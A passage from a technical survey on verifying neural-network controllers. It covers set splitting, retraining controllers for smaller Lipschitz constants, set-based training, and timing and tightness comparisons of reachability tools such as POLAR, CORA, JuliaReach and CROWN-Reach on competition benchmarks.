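Existing controllers with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons would have to be retrained or imitated by a Bernstein network. Albool and Shoukry tried imitation on TinyBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their Bernstein version of the model's last part gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test sentences. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of 6,321 single-word substitutions left the Bernstein version's answer unchanged. The original model kept its answer in all 6,321 cases, but the proofs cover only the Bernstein version.

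## Splitting the initial set and training controllers that are easier to verify

All the enclosures described so far become less accurate as the set of states gets wider. If a proof fails, an engineer can keep the same method and either split the initial set into smaller pieces or train a controller whose output varies less across the set.

### How many pieces a smaller remainder takes

For smooth functions, the remainder of an order-k enclosure is roughly proportional to the set's width to the power k + 1, so halving every width divides an order-1 remainder by about 4 and an order-3 remainder by about 16. But halving the widths of n uncertain state variables also splits one set into 2ⁿ pieces, and the tool has to prove the specification for every piece.

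Reducing the remainder by a factor of F requires splitting each axis into F^(1/(k+1)) pieces, or F^(n/(k+1)) pieces in total, where k is the order and n is the dimension. In four dimensions, this comes to F² pieces at order 1 and F pieces at order 3.

| Remainder divided by | Order 1: per axis | Order 1: total | Order 3: per axis | Order 3: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| 81 | 9 | 6,561 | 3 | 81 |
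| 256 | 16 | 65,536 | 4 | 256 |

Each order-3 piece takes more computation than an order-1 piece because a polynomial in four variables has up to 35 terms at order 3 and 5 at order 1. Multiplying two of them therefore takes up to 49 times as many products at order 3. If these multiplications dominated the running time, order 1 with more pieces would be faster as long as the remainder had to shrink by a factor of less than about 49.

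The rule does not hold for a ReLU neuron whose input range contains 0, because the error at the kink shrinks only in proportion to the range's width. Splitting still helps because the neuron's input range no longer contains 0 on many of the pieces. In a closed loop, splitting can help more than the rule predicts, since a smaller remainder in one control step keeps the neurons' ranges narrower in all later steps.

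### Piece counts in practice

Sasaki and colleagues list the splits each tool used in the 2026 competition. For TORA with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach cut the four initial ranges into 4, 4, 3 and 5 parts and analysed the 240 boxes one after another in 66 seconds. CROWN-Reach split only the cart's position and speed, into 12 pieces, and took 3 seconds. JuliaReach preserves less of the dependence between state and control input, which may explain part of the difference.

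The quadrotor has six uncertain variables, each with an initial range 0.8 wide. CROWN-Reach split three of these ranges into eight parts each and a fourth into two, which gave 1,024 pieces and a running time of 58 minutes. Splitting all six ranges into eight parts each would have given 262,144 pieces. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved the same specification in 33 seconds, apparently without splitting.

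JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's specification only for an initial set with one hundredth of the original width in each of the six variables. Covering the full set would take 10¹² boxes of that size, and at about 10 seconds per box, a single processor would need some 300,000 years. Splitting can therefore quickly become impractical, although larger boxes might also have worked here.

Moderate splitting adds little running time on a graphics processor. On the ten-joint robot arm, Shen and Chou increased the number of pieces from 1 to 512, and the running time rose only from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. The enclosure of the arm's tip became 13% narrower in one direction and 27% narrower in the other. This is a modest improvement for 512 pieces, which are only enough to halve the ranges of nine of the ten uncertain joint speeds.

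Splitting did more for long runs of the quadrotor with a neural controller. Shen and Chou cut the range of each of its three orientation angles in two, which gave eight pieces. In runs five times the standard length, the median ratio of the enclosure's volume to that of sampled states fell from 18.6 to 6.2, and the share of runs with infinite enclosures fell from 42% to 24%. In runs twice the standard length, the median ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.0, probably because the median excludes infinite enclosures and splitting made the enclosures of more difficult runs finite.

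### Retraining for a smaller Lipschitz constant

Splitting the initial set produces narrower pieces, and retraining can make the controller less sensitive to differences within each piece. ReachNN's error bound is proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant L times the set's width, so halving L reduces the bound as much as halving the width in every dimension, without increasing the number of pieces.

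Huang and colleagues tried this in 2019 on the controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, for which the computed L was 874.5. They sampled the controller's inputs and outputs and trained a new network to minimise

average error relative to the old network + λ · ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖⋯‖W_S‖.

The product is the layer-by-layer upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L of a ReLU network, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes it. The penalty acts on each weight matrix only in the direction it stretches most, so the network can keep what it has learned in the other directions.

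The new network had a computed L of 14.7, about one sixtieth of the old value. For a degree-3 polynomial over ranges 0.05 wide, this lowers the error bound computed in advance from about ±25 to ±0.42. With four inputs, the number of grid cells needed for a given precision is proportional to L⁴, so it falls by a factor of about 12.5 million. The retrained controller behaved similarly in simulation, and its reachable sets were much tighter. But Huang and colleagues also changed the architecture, from five layers with as few as one neuron to three layers of 50, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

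### Verification-aware distillation

A fixed λ is hard to choose because L stays large if λ is too small, and the new network no longer imitates the old one if λ is too large. *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the weighted sum with a rule for combining two gradients. Distillation means training a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" network's outputs. Training requires only the teacher's outputs at sampled states, so the method works without the original training data.

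In each training step, the program computes the gradient of the imitation error and the gradient of a penalty on L:

- If the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the program moves along the line that bisects it, which reduces both quantities.
- If the angle is larger, the program removes from the imitation gradient the part that would increase L.
- Once the imitation error is below a tolerance, the program does the reverse in cases of conflict, lowering L without increasing the imitation error.

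For example, suppose the gradients are (1, 0) for imitation and (−1, 1) for L. They conflict because their inner product, −1, is negative. Removing the conflicting part of the imitation gradient leaves (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1). A small step against this direction improves the imitation and leaves L almost unchanged.

The main test was a car that drives at constant speed along a corridor, turns a corner and passes a square obstacle. With the original controller, which had an L of 244.3, ReachNN's enclosure touched an obstacle at the 15th control step, and the run took 13 hours. With a student whose L was 100, the enclosure stayed clear of obstacles until step 34. With an L of 13.1, ReachNN verified all 40 steps in 78 minutes. Verisig did not prove the task for any of three tanh controllers, but it got further when L was smaller, reaching step 18 with an L of 17.1 and step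 6 with an L of 348.6.

The benefit depends on the tool. Fan and colleagues also trained controllers with different Lipschitz constants for plant 1 from the ReachNN tests.

| Tool | Small L | Medium L | Large L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 9.3: proven, 18 min | 100: unknown, 111 min | 390: unknown, 13 h |
| Verisig | 11.3: failed at step 22 | 100: failed at step 14 | 400: failed at step 5 |
| Sherlock | 8.3: proven, 6 s | 50: proven, 6 s | 93.6: proven, 6 s |

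Sherlock's results hardly changed, probably because its error bound does not depend on L. However, it was tested only up to L = 93.6, so the comparison does not cover the range where the other tools did worst.

The retraining option in ReachNN\* uses this method. In their 2020 paper on the tool, Fan, Huang and colleagues report that, for a version of plant 1 with an obstacle, the tool returned "unknown" after 3.5 hours with the original controller and "proven" after 103 seconds with the retrained one. For TORA with a ReLU controller, which the tool could already verify, retraining cut the analysis time from 1,126 to 12 seconds. These times exclude the distillation, which took 245 seconds on average.

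### Training on sets of states

Training on sets of states penalises the controller's sensitivity only around the states that occur in training, whereas a Lipschitz constant for the whole network also covers sharp changes in regions that the plant never visits. Koller, Ladner and Althoff developed the technique for supervised learning in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). Wendl, Koller and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

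Their algorithm puts a box of radius ε around each state and passes the box through the controller as a zonotope. The output is a zonotope of possible control inputs. During training, the usual reinforcement learning gradient moves the centre of this output zonotope towards inputs that earn more reward, while a penalty on the logarithm of its width shortens its generators.

The penalty can work against control. Suppose a plant's next state is x + u and its controller is u = −gx. States in [−ε, ε] then produce inputs in [−gε, gε], so the penalty pushes g towards 0, where the controller does nothing. But the next state is (1 − g)x, whose range is narrowest at g = 1. Only the reward keeps the controller responsive. A variant of the algorithm also penalises the width of the predicted future reward, which a second network estimates, so it can partly account for how the inputs affect the plant.

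Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting controllers for measurement errors up to nine times as large as they could for controllers trained by other methods. Training against individual worst-case errors did not improve the guaranteed results over standard training. On a navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with the standard method, 4.4 with the penalty on control inputs alone and 12.4 when the second network also processed sets.

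The 2026 competition includes this navigation task. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after 6 seconds. A square obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal. The two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one comes from standard training and the other from training on sets. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

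| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proven, 412 s, recursive splitting | proven, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proven, 135 s, 640 pieces | proven, 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not proven | proven, 7.6 s |

CORA is about 180 times faster, largely because it no longer has to split the initial set. The training method and CORA come from the same research group and both use zonotopes, which could favour CORA, but the other two tools also benefited. In tests by Wendl and colleagues, NNV also could verify only the robust controller, and it needed 32 minutes. All these figures come from one pair of networks.

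### Training through the reachability analysis

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, makes it possible to penalise the size of the closed loop's reachable set directly. Every operation in its analysis of plant and network has a derivative, so automatic differentiation can compute how a small change in each weight would affect the final enclosure. In May 2026, Shen and Chou used this to train controllers and models of plants. They minimised

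tracking error + λ · log(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all state variables and time steps. The logarithm prevents a few huge enclosures from dominating the training.

In the example with u = −gx, this penalty is lower when g is near 1, because it measures the range of the next state instead of the range of the control input. Weights that make the enclosure loose also increase the penalty, even if the true reachable set is small.

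At the start of training, enclosures over many steps can become so large that their gradients are useless. The program therefore begins with a single time step and gradually lengthens the run. Meanwhile, it reduces the radius of the initial set to the intended value.

Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random initial sets. The method made the enclosures substantially tighter, and prediction and tracking were only slightly worse than after ordinary training. For the pushing task, the guarantees apply only to a learned model of the object's motion.

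### A proof about a different controller

After retraining, the proof applies only to the new network. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), which also uses distillation to simplify networks, acknowledges that the two networks need not compute the same function. Fan and colleagues reply that the system they verify will run the retrained network. That is sufficient for an engineer who can replace the controller, but someone who has to assess an existing controller cannot rely on retraining and can still split the initial set.

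A proof for the student could also cover the teacher if their outputs never differed by more than D on the relevant states, because a tool could then add ±D to the student's remainder. But distillation measures the difference only at samples, and the difference can be large. In the car experiment, the imitation error tolerance was 0.05. If this is a mean squared error, as the definition of the loss suggests, typical differences could be as large as 0.22 for a steering command between −1 and 1. Adding that much to the remainder would probably make the proof fail.

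Retraining also seemed to affect performance in the experiments. The car with the smallest L turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle. In a test with a quadrotor that moves only vertically, the most robust controller from set-based training climbed more slowly and reached its goal later. Wendl and colleagues note that such cautious controllers can do worse than standard ones when measurement errors are small or absent. With large disturbances, however, Shen and Chou's planner, which combined their specially trained models with a penalty on large reachable sets, completed tasks more often than an ordinary planner with ordinarily trained models.

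A controller with a smaller safety margin or a slower response can still satisfy a specification that only requires the car to avoid the obstacle and reach the target. If the margin matters, the engineer can enlarge the obstacle in the specification so that a proof also guarantees the required distance.

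## Measured tightness and speed against other methods

Most comparisons between verification tools report a verdict and a running time for each problem. Fewer quantify the tightness of the enclosures, and those that do use different measures, so tightness is harder to compare than speed.

### Measuring tightness

The simplest measure of a Taylor model's tightness is the width of its remainder, which POLAR's ablation study used. It works for comparing versions of the same tool but not different kinds of tools, because it leaves out the polynomial. A plain range has no polynomial part apart from a constant, so its remainder is wide even when the range is exact. Polynomial zonotopes store their errors as generators and have no separate remainder.

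Researchers can compare any two tools by the size of their final sets. Since the true reachable set is usually unknown, they divide the enclosure's size by that of a set of sampled states, as Shen and Chou did. Samples rarely reach the edges of the true set, so this ratio makes enclosures look slightly looser than they are. A ratio of volumes also depends on the number of state variables. An enclosure that is 10% too wide in every direction has 1.2 times the true volume with two state variables and 3.1 times with twelve.

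A verdict records only whether the enclosure satisfies the specification. In *POLAR*'s tests, a tool proves that the system reaches its goal if the enclosure after the last control step lies entirely inside the target set. It disproves this if the enclosure and the target do not overlap, and any other result counts as "unknown". The quadrotor's target altitude range is 0.12 wide, so remainders of 0.002 and 0.0002 will usually lead to the same verdict.

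Finding the largest initial set on which a proof succeeds gives more information than the verdict alone. JuliaReach's verdict on the spacecraft-docking problem was "unknown" in both the 2022 competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*) and the 2026 competition (Sasaki and colleagues). But the initial set for which its developers proved the specification was 18 times as wide in each position and 14 times as wide in each velocity in 2026 as in 2022.

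### POLAR against four tools in 2022

In 2022, *POLAR* compared the new tool with ReachNN\*, Sherlock, Verisig 2.0 and NNV on 28 problems. Twenty-four came from the ReachNN tests, and the other four were cruise control, a six-state problem called QMPC, attitude control and the 12-state quadrotor.

The computer had a six-core Intel Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, and POLAR, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 each used a single core. ReachNN\* also used an NVIDIA GTX 1050 Ti graphics card. ReachNN\* ran out of memory on TORA, so the researchers moved those runs to a computer with 128 GB. The table shows some of the times in seconds. A dash means the tool does not support the problem.

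| Problem | States | POLAR | ReachNN\* | Sherlock | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1, ReLU | 2 | 13 | 29 | 42 | – |
| Plant 2, tanh | 2 | 3 | 75 | – | unknown |
| Plant 5, tanh | 3 | 31 | unknown | – | 265 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 19 | 1,130 | 35 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 30 | 13,350 | – | 121 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 6 | 312 | unknown | – | 5,045 |
| QMPC, tanh | 6 | 61 | – | – | 1,065 |
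| Attitude control, sigmoid | 6 | 194 | – | – | unknown |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 12 | 1,271 | – | – | unknown |

POLAR settled all 28 problems. ReachNN\* settled 20 of the 25 that it supports, Sherlock all 6 and Verisig 2.0 13 of 16.

*POLAR* reports that its tool was on average 8 times as fast as the next-fastest one, and up to 71 times as fast. A few extreme cases raise this average, and the median speedup in the published times is about 3.6. The factor of 71 comes from TORA with a mixed network, where ReachNN\* was the only other tool with a result. With a ReLU network, Sherlock took less than twice as long as POLAR.

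POLAR's lead on cruise control may also be smaller than it looks. *POLAR* reports that Verisig 2.0 took 5,045 seconds, but Verisig 2.0's developers had reported 1,512 seconds on one core for the same problem. On plant 1, plant 5 and TORA with sigmoid networks, *POLAR*'s times for Verisig 2.0 are only 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the developers' times, which a slower computer would explain. The same slowdown on cruise control would give about 2,200 seconds, and POLAR would be 7 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 instead of 16. Different settings or a shortage of memory could explain the rest of the difference.

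POLAR's developers ran all these tests. ReachNN\*'s five developers all worked on POLAR too, and one of them, Xin Chen, had also worked on Sherlock, so unfamiliarity with a competing tool is mainly a concern for Verisig 2.0 and NNV. Only these two competitors could attempt the quadrotor, because Sherlock handles only ReLU networks and ReachNN\* handles only a single control input. Verisig 2.0 failed as its remainders exploded, and NNV ran out of memory in the first control step.

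The tightness comparison with other tools relies on plots, in which POLAR has the tightest enclosure on all but one of the 24 ReachNN problems. On some problems, Verisig 2.0's enclosures almost coincide with POLAR's, so POLAR's advantage there is mostly speed.

### Star sets and NNV

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that NNV represents sets of neuron values as star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set consists of a centre plus vectors with variable coefficients. The coefficients of a star set can take any values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, whereas those of a zonotope can take any values between −1 and 1.

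This makes star sets tighter for ReLU. For a neuron with input z in [−1, 1] and output y, a star set can use the inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.5z + 0.5.

NNV's star sets can enclose a ReLU whose input range contains 0 in a triangle with half the area of the band that a zonotope needs. NNV can also compute the exact output set of a ReLU network by splitting the set in two at every such neuron, but the number of pieces can double with each split.

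NNV did not verify any of the problems tested in *POLAR*. On attitude control, it covered 25 of 30 control steps by splitting the set many times, then ran out of memory. On a version of Mountain Car with 150 control steps, NNV stopped after 65 steps and ReachNN\* after 90, while POLAR and Verisig 2.0 completed the run.

NNV's own developers got better results in the 2022 competition, using a computer with 64 GB of memory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV verified a cruise control problem in 19 seconds, though with a different controller. It also verified TORA for one of three controllers, which took 77 minutes and required splitting the problem into 768 pieces. POLAR verified the same TORA specification in 0.14 seconds without splitting. NNV failed on the unicycle, attitude control, quadrotor and docking problems.

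The network analysis is probably not the main problem, since star sets are tighter than zonotopes on a ReLU layer. NNV passes the control inputs to a plant analysis from CORA, which Schilling and colleagues found treats each set as new. This handover discards the dependency, and tighter star sets cannot restore it.

### POLAR-Express against six tools

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives: Verisig 2.0, NNV, CORA, JuliaReach, RINO, and a combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow\* in which the two tools exchange only ranges. RINO encloses the plant's motion with interval Taylor series, which are polynomials in time with interval coefficients. It supports only differentiable activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

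Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express, report that it was the fastest and tightest tool overall on problems with up to 12 state variables. In the same year, Ladner and Althoff's version of CORA with automatic refinement took 296 seconds on the quadrotor, while POLAR-Express took 529 seconds in its developers' tests, even with 12 threads. The computers differed, so these times do not establish which tool was faster, but they do show that the claim of overall superiority depended on the version of CORA and on who ran it.

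Wang and colleagues classify CORA as a range method because its polynomial zonotopes do not use the same variables as the initial state. CORA's success on the quadrotor suggests that keeping the initial state's variables matters less than having the state and control input share variables within each control step, as they do in CORA.

### POLAR's single year in the competition

POLAR entered the annual competition only in 2022, when developers still ran their tools on their own computers. POLAR ran on an Apple M1 with 8 GB of memory, and CORA and JuliaReach ran on two Intel processors. The table gives the times in seconds reported by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

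| Problem | POLAR | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, ReLU | 1.9 | 2.6 | under 1 |
| TORA, ReLU | 502 (36 pieces) | 11 | 2,040 (240 pieces) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 0.39 | 11 | 7 |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | 0.14 | 12 | 2 |
| Unicycle, ReLU | 4.8 | 3.9 | 93 (24 pieces) |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 10.5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 647 | 3,943 | unknown |
| Docking, tanh | unknown | unknown | unknown |

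No tool was fastest on every benchmark. POLAR was 6 times as fast as CORA on the quadrotor and about 90 times as fast on TORA with the ReLU/tanh controller, but CORA was 44 times as fast as POLAR on TORA with the ReLU controller. Small differences mean little because the measured times can include work other than the proof. For cruise control, for example, CORA spent more than a third of its 2.6 seconds on random simulations that look for violations before the proof begins.

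POLAR's times also vary between tests. Attitude control took 194 seconds in *POLAR*'s tests but 10.5 seconds in the competition, although the initial set, the network size and the number of control steps were the same. The quadrotor's time only halved, from 1,271 to 647 seconds. A faster processor could explain the halving but is unlikely to explain an 18-fold difference, so the developers probably also changed the settings or the program.

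The organisers introduced shared hardware in 2023, when the participants were CORA, JuliaReach and NNV (*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, 2023). CROWN-Reach and GoTube joined them in 2024 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, 2024). In 2025, immrax replaced GoTube, and in 2026 NNV did not take part. POLAR has therefore never run on the shared hardware and has no current competition result.

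### The 2026 results on shared hardware

In 2026, all tools ran on a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory. The table gives the results from Sasaki and colleagues for the three tools that analysed most of the problems.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proven, 33 s | proven, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 s | proven, 67 s | proven, 825 s |
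| TORA, ReLU | proven, 9.0 s | proven, 2.9 s | proven, 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid | proven, 4.7 s | proven, 7.1 s | proven, 0.15 s |
| TORA, ReLU/tanh | proven, 2.4 s | proven, 5.9 s | proven, 0.12 s |
| Attitude control | proven, 5.2 s | proven, 3.2 s | proven, 7.2 s |
| Cruise control | proven, 3.2 s | proven, 2.9 s | proven, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | proven, 8.0 s | proven, 10.5 s | proven, 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | proven, 4.1 s | proven, 0.6 s | proven, 4.1 s |
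| Docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | proven for a smaller initial set only, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | no result |

JuliaReach's developers also report proofs for the quadrotor and docking on smaller initial sets; these proofs took 9.5 and 7.5 seconds, respectively. CROWN-Reach's results list cart-pole as "Balancing". The table omits immrax because immrax assumes continuous feedback and so analyses a different closed loop.

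JuliaReach is by far the fastest tool on TORA with the sigmoid and ReLU/tanh controllers, where the initial ranges are only 0.02 to 0.03 wide and a linear enclosure of the network loses little precision. With the ReLU controller, the initial ranges are 0.1 wide and the run is four times as long, so JuliaReach has to split the initial set. On the quadrotor, whose initial ranges are much wider, CORA is 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, probably because its polynomial zonotopes can describe curved sets without splitting. On the double pendulum, however, CORA fails on the whole set, while the two tools that split it succeed.

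Running times also depend on how well a tool uses the server's 64 cores. JuliaReach analysed its 240 TORA boxes one after another, at about 0.27 seconds each. Spread over all the cores, the same work might take little more than a second, which would be faster than CROWN-Reach. CROWN-Reach analysed its 1,024 quadrotor pieces in parallel, so its 58-minute run could have used up to 60 hours of processor time. The published server specification lists no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach can use to compute its bounds on the network.

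Only a rough comparison with POLAR is possible. On the quadrotor, POLAR took 647 seconds and POLAR-Express took 529, which is 16 to 20 times as long as CORA's current time. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so CORA is probably faster on this problem unless POLAR has improved a great deal since 2023. The 2022 results give no reason to expect the same on every problem.

### Why docking and cart-pole remain difficult

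In the docking problem, a spacecraft must not exceed a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

This specification is the only nonlinear one in the competition, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tools' failure to this nonlinearity and describe the plant and the controller as relatively simple. But CORA's enclosure also grows rapidly over time, which the specification cannot cause. The network analysis is probably part of the problem, because the controller has 512 tanh neurons in its hidden layers and each initial position can vary by 36 metres.

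The specification also leaves little room for error. In the worst corner of the initial set, where both positions are 70 and both velocities are 0.28, the initial speed is 0.396, less than 2% below the limit of 0.403. In Wang and colleagues' model, the thrusters can change each velocity by up to 0.08 in one control step, more than ten times this margin. An enclosure therefore has to follow the control input closely from the start. When JuliaReach's developers halved the velocity range, the highest initial speed fell to 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance.

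Wang and colleagues simplify the specification by adding the speed limit to the model as a fifth state variable with its own differential equation. This lets the Taylor models preserve the dependency between the limit and the position.

Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes might be enough to solve the problem, but only if POLAR could prove the specification on every box. In 2022, POLAR's developers analysed four boxes at corners of the initial set, each 4 metres wide in position and 0.04 wide in velocity, and found no violation. Covering the whole set would take 15,876 such boxes. At the reported average of 57 seconds each, they would take ten and a half days on a single processor, or about four hours on 64 cores of the same speed.

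In the cart-pole problem, a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the problem's difficulty to its frequent control steps. The network reads the state every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. If errors grew by 1% per control step, they would be 1.6 times as large after 50 steps but 145 times as large after 500.

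The target is also very small. The cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere within 0.1 of zero and must stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 seconds onwards, so the enclosure must become 100 times narrower in both variables. Even if the controller reduces old errors, each control step adds new ones, and their combined size must stay below 0.001.

CORA proved the specification after its developers reduced every initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full initial set would take at least 81 boxes of this size. If each took as long as the first, CORA would need about five hours, but boxes further from the centre could be harder to verify.

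### How much settings and software change the times

The competition does not rank the tools, and Sasaki and colleagues warn that the choice of problems may favour some tools. The developers choose settings for each problem. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for all benchmarks, and JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. The published times exclude the time spent finding these settings, which an engineer would still have to do for a new problem.

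TORA with the ReLU controller shows how much settings can affect run time. In both 2022 and 2026, JuliaReach's developers split the initial set into the same 240 boxes and proved the specification. In 2022, they used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ and Taylor models of order 8 in time and 3 in the initial state, and the run took 34 minutes. In 2026, a tolerance of 0.03 and orders of 3 and 1 were enough, and the run took 66 seconds.

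Part of this speedup came from the developers' rewrite of the Taylor model libraries, which cut the time from 232 seconds in 2025 to 66 seconds. The rewrite also cut the double pendulum's time from 40 to 14 minutes. Almost all verdicts stayed the same.

CORA's time on the quadrotor fell even further, from 3,943 seconds in 2022 to 33 in 2026. The 2022 version already used a quadratic approximation in the first hidden layer and linear ones in the others, the same combination that Ladner and Althoff's refinement algorithm later chose automatically. So better software and faster hardware probably account for much of the speedup. A comparison between two tools can go out of date quickly even if neither changes its basic method.

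The networks have grown much less than the tools have improved. Both the 2022 and the 2026 reports give upper limits of a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 network inputs and 6 control inputs. CROWN-Reach's network analysis can handle much larger networks, but this advantage would show only on problems that include them. The 2026 results therefore cannot be used to predict which tool would be fastest on a controller with tens of thousands of neurons.
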